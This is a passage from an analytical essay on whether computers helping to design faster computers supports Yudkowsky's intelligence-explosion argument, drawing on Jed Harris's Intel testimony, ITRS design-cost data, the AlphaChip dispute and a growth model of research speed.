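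Tyler also pointed out that the idea wasn't new. The biologist Richard Dawkins ended his 1991 Royal Institution Christmas Lectures with *The genesis of purpose*. By Tyler's account, Dawkins explained there how computers help to design the next generation of computers, called the process "self-feeding co-evolution" and used the term "take off". Another critic of singularity theories traced the process back to the first circuit-design software and the first compilers, which translate code written by people into machine instructions. He accepted that the process might make growth faster than exponential for a time, but expected growth to flatten near physical limits.

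### Two separate claims

The objection has two parts. First, better tools produced part of the 18-month pace, so the premise misdescribes history. Second, computers have been improving computers for decades, so handing the research over to machines would start nothing new. Yudkowsky agrees about the history but thinks the handover would start something new.

In the 2013 report, just before presenting the 36-month sum, Yudkowsky lists "programs to help design CPUs" among the things engineers invented to improve chips. He adds in a footnote that the largest Core i7 processor has over two billion transistors and that "human engineering requires computer assistance" at this point. An engineer who placed one transistor per second, day and night, would need more than 60 years to lay out such a chip by hand.

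Engineers need computers, but we can't infer from this how much faster they would work with faster ones. They also need electricity, and twice as much of it wouldn't make them design chips twice as fast. The importance of the objection depends on how much research speeds up when its tools do.

The claim that nothing would be new depends partly on what "explosion" means. Tyler's *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* uses the word for exponential growth due to a chain reaction, as in a nuclear bomb. If computers help to produce better computers and their speed doubles every 18 months, that counts as an explosion in his sense, even if the doubling time never gets shorter. In Yudkowsky's 36-month sum, the doubling time shrinks.

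Doubling times vary widely even among nuclear chain reactions. Yudkowsky describes the first self-sustaining man-made one, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that are released after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced 1.0006 new ones per neutron, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. But the example shows that the same kind of loop can run much faster once it no longer depends on a delay.

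Tyler expects human-level machines to contribute extensively to research on the next generation of machines and so accelerate it, but he rejects the idea of a sudden beginning. In *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?*, he argues that development won't start from a "seed" made only of machines, because the seed is likely to be an existing company or organization. On this view, self-improvement doesn't begin on a particular day, but it may still be much faster once machines do most of the research than it is today.

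### Using computers and running on them

Yudkowsky answers Tyler in the last sentence of *Sustained Strong Recursion*: "Intel's engineers running on computers is not like Intel's engineers using computers." A faster computer reduces the time a human engineer spends waiting for results. If the engineer is a program running on the computer, it also reduces the time the engineer spends thinking between results.

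In Yudkowsky's bond analogy, researchers using computers is like buying a single bond, and researchers running on computers is like reinvesting the interest. He also describes some cases in between. Someone who buys a $100 bond every year, whatever he earns, would spend nearly all of an unexpected $10,000, and his later income would hardly change. If he had a habit of investing half of any money he found, the same $10,000 would clearly raise his later income, so only this second habit creates a strong feedback loop.

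The friend also suggests investing 0.1% of everything he earns, including the interest. Yudkowsky grants that this is a real, sustained loop, though an extremely weak one. At 5% interest and with no pay rises, the friend's income would take about 14,000 years to double.

Chip engineers get better computers with every generation, so the benefit repeats, and Tyler is right to call this a loop. They are more like the man who invests 0.1% of his income than the owner of a single bond. On this analogy, using computers and running on them differ in degree. Yudkowsky came close to saying so in the comments, where he wrote that "recursion" describes how one version of a system differs from another and isn't simply true or false of a system. He said the real question was whether having much more or much less computing power would change Intel's progress tremendously or only by a small fraction. Hanson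 replied that he didn't know where Yudkowsky drew the line between the two, and that even if a very simple model could define it, he didn't see how to extend the definition to realistic models.

Another reason the past is a poor guide, according to Yudkowsky, is that people could never use their great gains from inventing agriculture, science and computers to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the basic algorithms their brains run on. Tyler thought this undervalued tools and culture, which he said make the difference between mud huts and spaceships. His example was a woman who photographs an IQ test with her phone, sends it to a company that solves such tests for money, and finishes within 20 minutes with an extremely high score. Her tools make her much more capable without changing her brain, but they can't speed up the parts of a job she has to do herself, such as reading,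 deciding and typing.

### The Intel test

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment to find out how strong the existing loop was. He asked how much longer the next generation of chips would take if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998. He also asked how much sooner it would arrive if they had computers from 2018, sealed in black boxes so that the engineers could use them but learn nothing from how they worked. At one doubling every 18 months, computers become about 100 times faster in ten years, so the test compares Intel's own machines with ones about 100 times slower and 100 times faster.

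Yudkowsky guessed that the doubling time would go from 18 months to about 19 with the old machines and about 17 with the new ones. He thought a doubling every 1.8 months, which would let Intel catch up with the 2018 machines in a year, was far off, because computing power didn't seem to be what limited Intel's research. He supposed that Intel spent much less on computers than on salaries and factories, but he had no figures and invited anyone from Intel to correct him.

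If the doubling time fell from 18 months to 17, research would go about 6% faster. Researchers who ran on the 2018 machines would think 100 times faster. This difference between using the machines and running on them doesn't depend on his guess being accurate. Even if using the sealed machines had doubled the pace of Intel's research, running on them would have sped it up 50 times as much, provided that factories and experiments sped up too.

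His argument from spending is weaker than it looks. A company will keep buying computing power until more is no longer worth the price, so a small computer budget does suggest that a little more would bring little benefit. But if the engineers need each computer to be faster than any on sale, the budget could be small even though the speed of the machines was holding up the work.

Tyler accepted that faster chips had only minor direct effects on productivity within Intel, but called this "the wrong sum". Intel's chips also help the people who write the software tools that Intel uses, the makers of monitors and other parts, and the people who put information on the internet that Intel's employees read. He called the chips one organ in a self-improving civilization. The criticism is fair, because the test takes modern computers away from Intel but not from its suppliers. Taking them away from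 everybody would surely do more damage.

Tyler's evidence for the wider loop is less convincing. He argued that we wouldn't see steady technological progress unless we were part of a self-improving system. But accumulated knowledge and growing research teams could also produce steady progress, and Intel's research effort did grow exponentially. His argument makes it plausible that the loop exists throughout the economy, but provides no evidence of how strong it is.

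Another commenter, who claimed to have designed chips, objected that engineers could not have developed the latest designs on 1998 hardware. Intel had built a research chip with about the performance of the best 1998 supercomputers, roughly a trillion operations per second, and simulating a chip takes more computing power than the chip provides. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines into a cluster. It would spend more on computers, but he expected the cost to remain an insignificant part of its budget. He conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a real problem.

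### Jed Harris's testimony

Jed Harris then took up Yudkowsky's invitation. He had spent two years in Intel's process engineering group, which develops manufacturing methods, and had run its AI lab. In the comments under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he wrote that more computing power leads to faster progress, that the relationship is probably close to linear, and that "the multiplier is not small".

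Harris's first example was the critical path, the slowest chain of signals in a chip, which limits how fast the whole chip can run. Engineers use physics simulations to find these paths and check their fixes. Better simulations let them leave smaller safety margins, and available computing power usually limits how good the simulations are. Engineers also couldn't just shrink an old design, as another commenter had suggested, because the physics changes with size and the critical paths move in ways that are hard to predict.

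The second example was a colleague who had worked out how to watch a running chip with an electron microscope. He had to write a lot of software to connect the microscope, the images and the chip. With the finished tool, he found the cause of serious manufacturing problems that nobody had been able to diagnose. Harris concluded that progress often depends on how quickly people can try out and develop new tools. Faster computers help because they let programmers use less efficient code that is easier to change. The example supports Harris's claim about computing power, but the colleague also had to have the idea and write the program, which suggests that a faster programmer would have helped too.

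Harris denied that Intel could generally replace faster processors with larger clusters. He said that few people could write software that ran well on many processors at once, and that such software was much harder to change. If he was right, Yudkowsky's answer about clusters of old machines fails, at least for new kinds of simulation, and so does the inference from Intel's small computer budget.

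Yudkowsky asked him for a rough estimate of the effect of the 1998 and 2018 machines. Harris thought it would be more useful to imagine that Intel always had computers from ten years in the future or ten years in the past. His answer was quite different for the two main parts of the work:

| Part of the work | Effect of always having computers from ten years ahead |
|---|---|
| Designing, testing and debugging a chip | Cycles would run hundreds of times faster |
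| Developing the manufacturing process | Probably some gain, but Harris assumed none |

He was moderately sure about design. He called his assumption about manufacturing very conservative, explaining that he had never been a process designer and that much of the physical experimentation wouldn't go any faster.

Manufacturing limits how many transistors fit on a chip. If manufacturing doesn't speed up at all, transistor density grows as before, and the effect on Moore's original law is even smaller than Yudkowsky's one month. Computing speed could still rise, because engineers would get more out of the same number of transistors. Harris guessed that with faster computers, Intel would have tried much more radical designs. Only about a tenth of the devices on a chip changed state in any clock cycle, so a design that did more things in parallel might use the rest. With computers ten years older,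 Intel would have had to be extremely cautious, and new designs would have appeared much more slowly.

Harris's "close to linear" therefore applies to design, not to the doubling of computing speed as a whole. If every part of the work sped up in proportion to computing power, machines 100 times faster would cut the doubling time from 18 months to less than a week. Harris didn't predict anything like that. He considered a case in which manufacturing progress also followed computing power, and said the growth curve would then have a different exponent, but he called that assumption "a very big 'if'".

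He also observed that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, because faster computers had done the extra work. This is the best evidence in the exchange that Yudkowsky's premise is incomplete, because it suggests that engineers needed better computers just to keep their old pace. It also shows a weakness in the Intel test, which covers only the next generation of chips. If Intel had to keep its 1998 machines permanently, the delay would grow with every generation, as designs became more complex and the computers stayed the same.

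Yudkowsky thanked Harris and said he'd had no idea that Intel depended so heavily on simulating the physics of its chips, but he didn't make a new estimate. Harris had ended his first comment by saying that he didn't really know how much difference computing power made, but thought Yudkowsky's specific claim was wrong. Harris was one former employee working from memory, so measurements of how much design tools have helped engineers are better evidence of the size of the effect.

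### Why progress survived the stall in clock speeds

If chip design depended on fast computers, one might expect progress to have slowed when processors stopped getting much faster at serial work in 2004. Yudkowsky raised this with Harris and asked whether he would predict a slowdown in Moore's law. Harris didn't expect much of one, because programmers had gradually learned to spread fairly structured calculations over dozens of processors with almost no loss, and in many cases over hundreds. He thought Intel could keep benefiting from this for about ten years. The shift to parallel computing would mainly hinder major new ways of simulating chips, because parallel programs are harder to change.

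Another commenter under *Sustained Strong Recursion* objected that if parallel software was poor, the stall should have slowed Moore's law, and if it was good, Intel could have sped Moore's law up by spending more on computers. For the old pace to continue, parallel software would have had to improve at just the right rate, which the commenter considered implausible.

When two people resumed the argument in 2012, the skeptic pointed out that if simulations needed an exponentially growing number of steps in strict sequence, nobody could buy more speed than the best single machine offered. If the number of steps doubled every 18 months, a simulation that took one month in 2004 would have taken more than five years by 2013, when transistor density was still on trend. The skeptic was right that serial speed alone can't have determined the pace of progress.

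This argument requires each generation of chips to need more simulation than the last, which Harris's remark about growing complexity supports. If the amount had stayed the same, computers that stopped getting faster would have kept the work at its existing pace, and the 18-month doubling could have continued. But total computing power kept rising after 2004 because chips came with more processors, so the stall in speed doesn't show that computing power was unimportant.

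The skeptic also asked why Intel hadn't bought more machines. Harris's defender answered that Moore's law was a shared business plan. Companies designed chips years in advance, turned to parallel processors when clock speeds stalled, and bought enough computing power to stay on schedule at the lowest cost. Within a year or two the same money would buy machines twice as fast, so companies had little reason to buy far ahead. He added that the chip company Nvidia did pay for large, expensive machines built to emulate its new designs.

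This explains why the trend stayed smooth without a coincidence. But the skeptic noticed that accepting it means giving up part of Harris's case. If companies could have gone faster by buying more computers and chose not to, then the plan set the pace rather than computing power. And if rivals were already pushing each other to go as fast as they could, as the record of the 1990s suggests, their decision not to buy more machines implies that the extra speed wasn't worth the money.

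Even so, this is weak evidence of what a hundredfold increase would have done. Intel would have needed about 100 times as many machines in 2008 to match the total computing power of 2018. If computers had made up 1% of its spending, buying them would have doubled its costs. Intel could have had good reason not to buy them at that price and still have benefited greatly from getting them for free, as it does in Yudkowsky's test.

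Harris's defender described simulation as a partial bottleneck, like a programmer's wait for a compiler. He supposed, for illustration, that an engineer spends 30% of the time waiting for simulations. If that were true of all the work behind a doubling, computers 100 times faster would cut 18 months to just under 13. Computers 100 times slower would stretch it to 46 years if the engineers insisted on running the same simulations, though in practice they would use clusters, run cruder simulations and design more cautiously. Faster computers can save only the time engineers now spend waiting, whereas slower ones can add any amount of waiting, and Yudkowsky's guesses of 17 and 19 months don't reflect this difference.

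## How much computers have sped up chip research

Jed Harris remembered that computers helped a great deal in designing chips, and assumed they did little for manufacturing. *Intel HPC environment for Silicon Design and Key Learnings* (Krishnapura, Nallapa and colleagues, 2009) reports that in 2009 Intel used 80% of its servers, about 64,000, for chip design and the rest for its offices, factories and business systems. But a task that needs a lot of computing may not get much shorter when computers get faster.

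### From architecture to factory

Architects first decide which blocks a chip will contain and how the blocks will exchange data. They test a proposal by running a software model of it. Faster computers let them compare more proposals in the same time, but those comparisons don't show which features customers will want. Nvidia now has AI agents run many of these experiments and narrow down the options, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. The article gives no figure for the time saved by using agents for this work.

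Engineers then describe the chip's logic in code, usually at the register-transfer level (RTL), which specifies how data moves between small storage units called registers at each tick of the clock. A synthesis program translates the code into logic gates, the circuits that perform elementary operations such as AND and OR. A faster computer speeds up this translation but doesn't reduce the time engineers spend thinking about the code.

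Circuit simulation predicts how the gates will behave electrically by calculating the voltages and currents in a circuit repeatedly, at time steps a tiny fraction of a second apart. This is too slow for a whole chip, so engineers simulate small circuits in detail and build simpler models from the results. ITRS's *Design* (2011), a chapter of the chip industry's international roadmap, describes using these models to add up the delays along each path through the gates in ordinary logic, and to run many simulations of memory with random variations in the transistors. Faster computers let engineers finish these runs sooner or do more of them.

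In automatic layout, a placement program positions the gates and larger blocks on the chip, and a routing program draws the wires between them. There are far too many possible arrangements to check them all, so the programs start with a rough layout and keep improving it. A faster computer can finish sooner or spend the same time looking for a better layout.

Verification checks that the design does what it should. In logic simulation, engineers run tests on a software copy of the chip. In formal verification, they use a program to try to prove mathematically that a certain kind of error can't occur. In hardware emulation, they configure the circuits of a reconfigurable machine to behave like the new chip. The machine runs much faster than a software copy, so engineers can try real programs on the design before the chip exists.

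Design teams spend much of their effort on verification. ITRS's *Design* (2001) reports that microprocessor teams had twice as many verification engineers as design engineers. Krishnapura and colleagues report that by 2009 Intel was running more than 100,000 simulation jobs a week for each chip, for several quarters. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, still calls verification the "long pole" of chip design, meaning the step that takes longest.

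Verification also provides a direct example of new chips speeding up work on the next ones. In July 2026 Nvidia announced that two widely used verification programs ran 1.5 times as fast on its Vera processors, which it is using to design their successors. Nvidia describes the results as early tests on selected tasks. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026) explains that such work depends on fast individual processor cores, so it can't easily be moved to graphics chips. If half of a design cycle were spent waiting for these programs, a 1.5-fold speed-up would shorten the cycle by a sixth. The saving would be smaller if engineers spent part of that half writing tests and tracking down errors.

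Most of the recent gain in Intel's design servers comes from having more cores. Intel's *Increasing EDA Performance and Throughput* reports that a newer server completed design work up to 2.17 times as fast as one from the previous generation. But it had 64 cores instead of 32, so each core did only about 9% more. Extra cores help with thousands of separate tests, but not much with a single long one. More computing also requires more software licenses, which Intel estimated cost about $4 for every $1 spent on servers. Expanding its computing would therefore have cost Intel more than the price of the machines, which weakens Yudkowsky's inference from the company's small hardware budget.

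### Masks and manufacturing

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate called a mask to print circuits onto silicon. The features are so small that the light blurs them, rounding corners and shortening lines. Engineers compensate by distorting the pattern on the mask, a technique called optical proximity correction. A program predicts how each shape will print, adjusts its edges and repeats until the predicted shape is close enough to the intended one. Intel split this work into 16,000 to 23,000 jobs for each complex layer of a chip.

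More computing shortened tapeout, the final preparation of a chip design for manufacturing. Intel's *High-Performance Computing For Silicon Design* reports that tapeout took 25 days for the company's first 65-nanometer microprocessor and 10 days for its first 45-nanometer one. Intel built a new computing system for tapeout between the two. The chips were different, and the system included new storage and networks as well as processors, so the 15 days saved don't measure the effect of faster chips alone.

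Fifteen days is less than 3% of an 18-month doubling time. By a rule of thumb that ITRS calls simplistic, a week of design time is worth about 1% of performance, so Intel gained about 2%. Demand for computing also kept growing, and the system eventually had to handle almost 30 times as much work.

Intel could also use faster processors to save money instead of time. In one of its mask-correction tests, 30 older servers took 11 minutes and 41 seconds, while six newer ones took 10 minutes and 25 seconds. The company needed a fifth as many servers, but the work finished just 11% sooner.

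Process engineers, who develop the manufacturing recipe, use simulations to predict how changes in materials and dimensions will affect a transistor. According to ITRS, these simulations are valuable because they can explore many variations automatically, quickly and cheaply. They can reduce the number of experiments, but engineers still have to make and measure test wafers. Computers also control the factory equipment, but a faster processor doesn't speed up chemical reactions. ITRS says that manufacturing a chip takes weeks, while designing and verifying it takes months or years.

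### What a chip would cost with the tools of 1990

ITRS has estimated how much money design tools save. Its example for 2011 is a chip for a portable consumer device, with 48.9 million logic gates. Designing the hardware cost about $25.7 million. ITRS calculated that it would have cost about $7.7 billion without the improvements in design methods between 1993 and 2009.

The calculation starts with the number of gates an average designer can complete in a year. The research firm Gartner/Dataquest put this at 4,000 in 1990 and estimated how much each later innovation had raised it, reaching 1.2 million by 2009. At the 2009 rate, the 2011 chip takes about 41 designer-years, which ITRS multiplies by the yearly cost of a designer and the designer's software. At the 1990 rate, the same chip would take more than 12,000 designer-years. The 300-fold difference in cost comes entirely from the increase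 in designers' output.

Nobody would have spent $7.7 billion on such a chip. ITRS acknowledges that companies might have made less valuable chips instead. The estimate therefore shows how much more complex chips could become for a given budget, but it is weak evidence of how much longer the industry would have taken to double computing speed.

The gap between real and hypothetical costs grew quickly from one edition to the next. In 2001 the figures were about $15 million and $342 million. For 2009, ITRS gave $15.7 million and about $1.8 billion. The inputs are uncertain too. A Japanese working group estimated that designers produced six times as much new logic in 1999 as Gartner/Dataquest had estimated. Design & Reuse reports that several people in the industry traced a famous ITRS slide on design costs to data from a single design at one company. ITRS was also not a neutral source, because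 it was arguing that the industry invested too little in design technology.

Its list of innovations makes it possible to separate the sources of the 300-fold gain:

| Change in design methods, 1990–2009 | Effect on designers' output |
|---|---|
| Reusing finished blocks | About 18 times |
| Filling chips with many identical processor cores | 2 times |
| Engineers who take a block all the way from code to layout | 1.6 times |
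| Better software for layout, verification and modeling | 5 times |
| All of them together | 300 times |

Reuse accounts for the largest part. A designer who copies a finished block of a million gates gets credit for a million gates without designing them again. Better software accounts for a factor of five. Faster hardware is not on the list.

Faster hardware also contributed. Layout and verification programs that could handle millions of gates would have been useless on machines that took years to run them. Better software and faster hardware depended on each other, so the total gain can't be divided neatly between them. But even if hardware accounted for all of it, designers' output rose much less than computing speed. Between 1990 and 2011, designers' output grew 300-fold, while a doubling every 18 months would have made computers about 16,000 times faster.

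### Why the design gap did not stop progress

In 1997 the research consortium SEMATECH warned that chip manufacturing capability was growing by about 40% a year, but design capability by only about 20%. With unchanged methods, companies would have needed to double their design effort every four and a half years to keep using all the transistors they could make. Yet Foster (2013) says in *Why the design productivity gap never happened* that the industry never felt the effects of this gap.

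Part of the explanation may be that designers' output, by the ITRS's measure, grew by an average of 31% a year from 1990 to 2011, much faster than the rate in SEMATECH's warning. The number of transistors on a chip grows by 41% a year if it doubles every two years. At those rates, design effort has to double only about every nine years, which is much easier for companies to manage. Much of the growth in output came from reusing designs, and verification teams also grew.

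This made it possible to design more complex chips, but not necessarily to design them faster. ITRS calculated in 2001 that designers' productivity had to double with each generation of manufacturing technology for them to stay free to decide what to put on a chip, and that a 42% rise would not be enough. Doubling productivity only lets designers complete a chip with twice as many transistors in the same time. This agrees with Harris's observation that design cycles had not shortened.

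Chip design is still expensive. One firm estimated that a 2-nanometer chip would cost $725 million to design. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* notes that the estimate assumes traditional methods without AI tools, and that large companies already have many of the parts they need.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their software, later named AlphaChip, could plan a chip's layout in under six hours, and that its plans were at least as good as those of human experts. AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves through trial and reward. It places a chip's large blocks, such as memory arrays, one at a time, then receives a score based on wire length and how crowded the layout is.

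A 2022 study by other researchers at Google found that a well-implemented version of simulated annealing, an older method, did better than AlphaChip. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and accepts changes for the worse less and less often as it runs. An academic team also failed to confirm AlphaChip's advantage. Google's researchers replied that the team had skipped the program's pre-training, used too little computing power and tested it on outdated chip technology.

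Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, this time with Google's pre-trained model, more computing power, twice as many training rounds and 7-nanometer designs. Annealing and human experts still beat AlphaChip while using far fewer computing resources. The team collected training data with half as many parallel jobs as Google had, but argues that this only slows training. It left out a newer option that combines AlphaChip with another placement program because it wanted to test the original claim.

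As of November 2025, Google had still not fully released the data and code behind the *Nature* paper, so outsiders can't settle the matter by repeating the original experiment. Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* reports that Google's Jeff Dean continues to cite AlphaChip as a success. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) still treats expert quality as a goal for such programs and proposes that they learn from experts' layouts. Even if Google is right, the six hours cover only one part of the layout, so we can't infer from them how much sooner a finished chip arrives.

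The dispute also produced a rare measurement of how much software improvements can help without a faster processor. Cheng and colleagues improved their annealing program by adding a search technique from 1994 and running parts of the search in parallel. The new version's layouts scored up to 26% better than the old version's in the same running time, with a quarter of the computing resources.

### Other AI design tools

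Nvidia reports the largest time saving for a specific task. A standard cell is a small ready-made circuit, such as a single gate, and each new manufacturing process needs redesigned versions of up to 3,000 of them. Nvidia's Dally says this used to take eight people about ten months, and that the company's reinforcement-learning program NVCell now does it overnight on one graphics processor. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier version could complete 92% of the cells without breaking design or electrical rules, so the rest presumably needed more work.

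Nvidia saves about 80 months of engineers' labor each time it moves to a new process, but the reduction in the time it takes to finish a chip could be much smaller. If other engineers used to work on the architecture and logic while the cells were being redesigned, the new chip may arrive little or no earlier. Dally says Nvidia is still a long way from having AI design a chip without human input.

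Google's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to computer code and automatic tests to select the best ones. It simplified the code for an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists this as an example of AI-driven chip design and notes that evaluations of such methods on AI chips are still scarce. The change affects the logic step and improves the circuit, but it isn't evidence that Google's engineers finished their design sooner.

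In 2026 the main suppliers of chip design software also promoted AI agents that operate their existing tools. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) found that every claimed speed-up was reported by the supplier or a customer, often as an "up to" figure, and that the claims used different baselines. The table includes a statement by the chairman of Empyrean, a smaller supplier, and customers' results from two articles in the Finnish magazine ETN, *Cadence tuo tekoälyagentit sirujen suunnitteluun* and *AI-agentti vie suunnittelun RTL-tasolta valmiiksi piiriksi*.

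| Supplier of the agent | Step | Reported gain | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Verification of some blocks | About 90% less work | Altera, a customer |
| Cadence | Formal verification | Up to 4 times faster | Tenstorrent, a customer |
| Synopsys | Writing RTL code | 10–30% higher productivity | Fujitsu, a customer |
| Empyrean | A layout task | One week instead of four | Empyrean's chairman |

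None of these figures covers a complete design cycle. Even if a few blocks become ten times easier to verify, the chip can't be finished until the slowest remaining block is done. Synopsys also has human engineers approve its agents' work.

*Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) comes closest to a full cycle. Its AI agents started from a published algorithm for compressing the working memory of language models. In about 80 hours, they designed an accelerator for it, verified the design and loaded it onto an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture. The system's developers, who measured the time themselves, say a new chip normally takes hundreds of people 18 to 36 months and costs more than $400 million. The two timescales aren't directly comparable, because the agents built a much smaller product and didn't have to prepare it for a factory.

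A better design language can help AI agents, as it helped human engineers. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026) tested two leading AI models on eleven hardware tasks. When the models described a circuit in a higher-level language and let a program translate it into RTL, the resulting circuits ran on average 2.31 times as fast as those the models wrote directly in RTL. The experiment ran each case only once and measured the speed of the circuits rather than the time needed to design them.

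### Chip design compared with lithography tools

Yudkowsky's 2013 reader had the impression that computers matter more for designing chips than for designing lithography machines. Intel's use of servers is consistent with this but doesn't test it, because Intel buys its lithography machines from other companies. A proper test would compare the time that faster computers save in developing each product, and none of the figures above measures this for lithography machines.

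Computers do matter a great deal for using lithography machines. Mask correction lets a machine print finer features than it could with an uncorrected mask, so part of the progress in lithography is progress in computing. One of Synopsys's AI agents now covers mask preparation and manufacturing simulation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*.

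The same reader estimated that computing held up research in their lab for about one week a month, and people held it up for the rest. If chip research were similar, even infinitely fast computers would reduce a month's work to about three weeks.

SEMATECH's warning also shows that heavy use of computers doesn't guarantee rapid progress. Design used most of the computing, but manufacturing capability was growing twice as fast, according to the consortium's figures. Chip designers may need computers more than lithography machine builders do, but transistor density depends mainly on manufacturing.

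## How much of the explosion survives the objection

Computing speed kept doubling every 18 months even as researchers' tools got faster. If the faster tools helped them, each doubling must have taken more work than the one before, or the doubling time would have shrunk.

Suppose that tools twice as fast let people do research 1.41 times as fast (the square root of 2). For doublings to keep arriving every 18 months, each must have needed 1.41 times as much work as the last. Now suppose the researchers themselves run on the computers. After the first doubling, their minds and tools both run twice as fast, so they do research twice as fast. But the second doubling takes 1.41 times as much work, so it lasts 12.7 months instead of the 9 in Yudkowsky's sum. The third lasts 9 months instead of 4.5. All the doublings together take 61 months instead of 36, so in this example the explosion happens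 later but is not prevented.

### Adding tools to a growth equation

The derivation below is new. It adds the speed of tools to an equation from the economist Charles Jones (1995), which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains. In Jones's equation, technological progress depends on the number of researchers and the current level of technology. One exponent accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and another for new ideas getting harder to find.

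Let *h* be the speed at which researchers think, with 1 for humans, and let *s* be computing speed as before. Research pace is then

pace = *h*^(1−*a*) × *s*^*a*

The exponent *a* is the assistance elasticity. Making tools *k* times faster multiplies the pace of research by *k*^*a*, so *a* = 0 means that faster tools don't help, and *a* = 1 means that research speeds up in proportion to them. If minds and tools both become *k* times faster, research goes *k* times as fast, as the research-time rule requires.

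Computing speed grows according to the pace, the number of researchers *N* and the difficulty of the work:

d*s*/d*t* = *c* × *s*^*p* × *N* × pace

The exponent *p* describes how difficult it is to increase computing speed. If *p* is 1, a given amount of research always raises speed by the same percentage. If *p* is 0, that research always adds the same number of operations per second, which is a smaller percentage as computers get faster.

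In the past, *h* was 1. Suppose the number of researchers grew as *s*^*v*, so that *v* measures how fast staff grew compared with computing speed. Then d*s*/d*t* was proportional to *s*^(*p*+*v*+*a*). Growth was exponential, which requires an exponent of 1, so

*p* = 1 − *a* − *v*

Better tools and extra staff therefore concealed rising difficulty. The constant *c* is 1/26 per month, since that gives a doubling every 18 months.

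Now let the researchers run on the computers, so that *h* = *s*, and keep their number fixed. Their pace is *s*^(1−*a*) × *s*^*a*, which is simply *s*, and the equation becomes

d*s*/d*t* = *s*^(2−*a*−*v*)/26

If *a* + *v* is below 1, the times needed for each small gain in speed, from 1 to infinity, add up to 26/(1 − *a* − *v*) months. If *a* + *v* is exactly 1, speed doubles every 18 months forever. If it is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Yudkowsky's equation is the special case in which *a* and *v* are both zero.

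The table gives the results when staff did not grow in the past (*v* = 0).

| Assistance elasticity (*a*) | First doubling | Speed 1,000 times the start | Infinite speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 months | 26 months | 26 months |
| 0.5 | 15 months | 50 months | 52 months |
| 0.9 | 17.4 months | 130 months | 260 months |
| 1 | 18 months | 180 months | Never |

At *a* = 0.9 the model still has a singularity, but the first doubling comes only about two weeks early. Physical limits also matter much more than in Yudkowsky's version. When computers are 1,000 times faster, half of the 260 months before the singularity still remain, so a limit at that level would stop growth before it became dramatic.

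The condition *a* + *v* < 1 is equivalent to *p* > 0. A singularity still occurs if a fixed amount of research, done with fixed tools, adds more operations per second to a fast computer than to a slow one, even if the percentage gain is smaller.

The researchers would notice a slowdown. Human engineers' tools kept getting faster relative to their own thinking, but the tools of researchers who run on computers speed up only as much as their minds do. At *a* = 0.5, the first doubling takes 21.5 months of research time instead of 18, and each later doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. Computing speed would then grow quadratically with research time, which is still fast enough to reach infinity in a finite time by outside clocks.

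### Estimates of the assistance elasticity

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky guessed that machines about 100 times faster would cut Intel's doubling time from 18 months to 17. Research would go 18/17 times as fast, so 100^*a* = 18/17, and *a* is about 0.012. His guess of 19 months with machines 100 times slower gives almost the same value. If he was right, accounting for the objection makes the predicted date of infinite speed about ten days later.

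He also named two answers that he thought would be way off, and they match two rows of the table. One was that Intel, using computers from 1998, would fall back to adding only as many transistors per year as it did in 1998, which is what *a* = 1 implies. The other was that transistor counts would double every 1.8 months with computers from 2018. That would be a tenfold speed-up from machines 100 times faster, so *a* would be 0.5.

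Harris's "close to linear" means *a* is near 1 for chip design. He assumed no effect on manufacturing, so *a* is zero there. His testimony doesn't give a value for computing speed as a whole, which depends on how much design and manufacturing each contribute. If they contribute equally, with an exponent of one half each, *a* is about 0.5.

Chip designers' output rose 300-fold while computing speed rose 16,000-fold over the same years, which gives another rough range for *a* in design. If faster computers caused the whole gain in output, *a* was 0.59. If they caused only the fivefold part that the industry attributes to better design software, *a* was 0.17. The higher figure is probably much too high, because it doesn't account for the reuse of finished blocks.

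A value of *a* for chip companies alone could still be too low, because *a* should also include the benefits outside Intel that Tyler pointed out. I don't know of any measurement that includes them. But if *a* = 1, machines 100 times faster would cut the doubling time to less than a week, which is hard to believe when a factory takes weeks to make a chip.

### How fast the number of researchers grew

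Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research effort had risen substantially across industries, products and firms while research productivity fell sharply. Moore's law is one of their main examples. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The economists derive this number of "effective" researchers from research spending and the wages of skilled workers.

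We get *v* by comparing this 18-fold increase with the increase in chip density over the same period, 1971 to 2014. At a doubling every two years, density rose about 3 million-fold in those 43 years. Since 3 million to the power 0.19 is about 18, *v* is about 0.19. At a doubling every 18 months, it would be about 0.15. A value of 0.2 is therefore reasonable for chip density and slightly favors the critics.

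With *a* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.2, speed becomes infinite after about 87 months. It reaches 1,000 times its starting value after about 76 months, whereas the historical trend would take 180. If the number of software researchers kept growing as *s*^0.2 instead of staying fixed, the time to infinite speed would fall back to 52 months.

Staff growth therefore matters less than the 18-fold increase might suggest. It would remove the singularity on its own only if the number of researchers had grown as fast as computing speed. Yudkowsky cites Carl Shulman's observation that Intel does not employ the 343 million people that such growth would imply.

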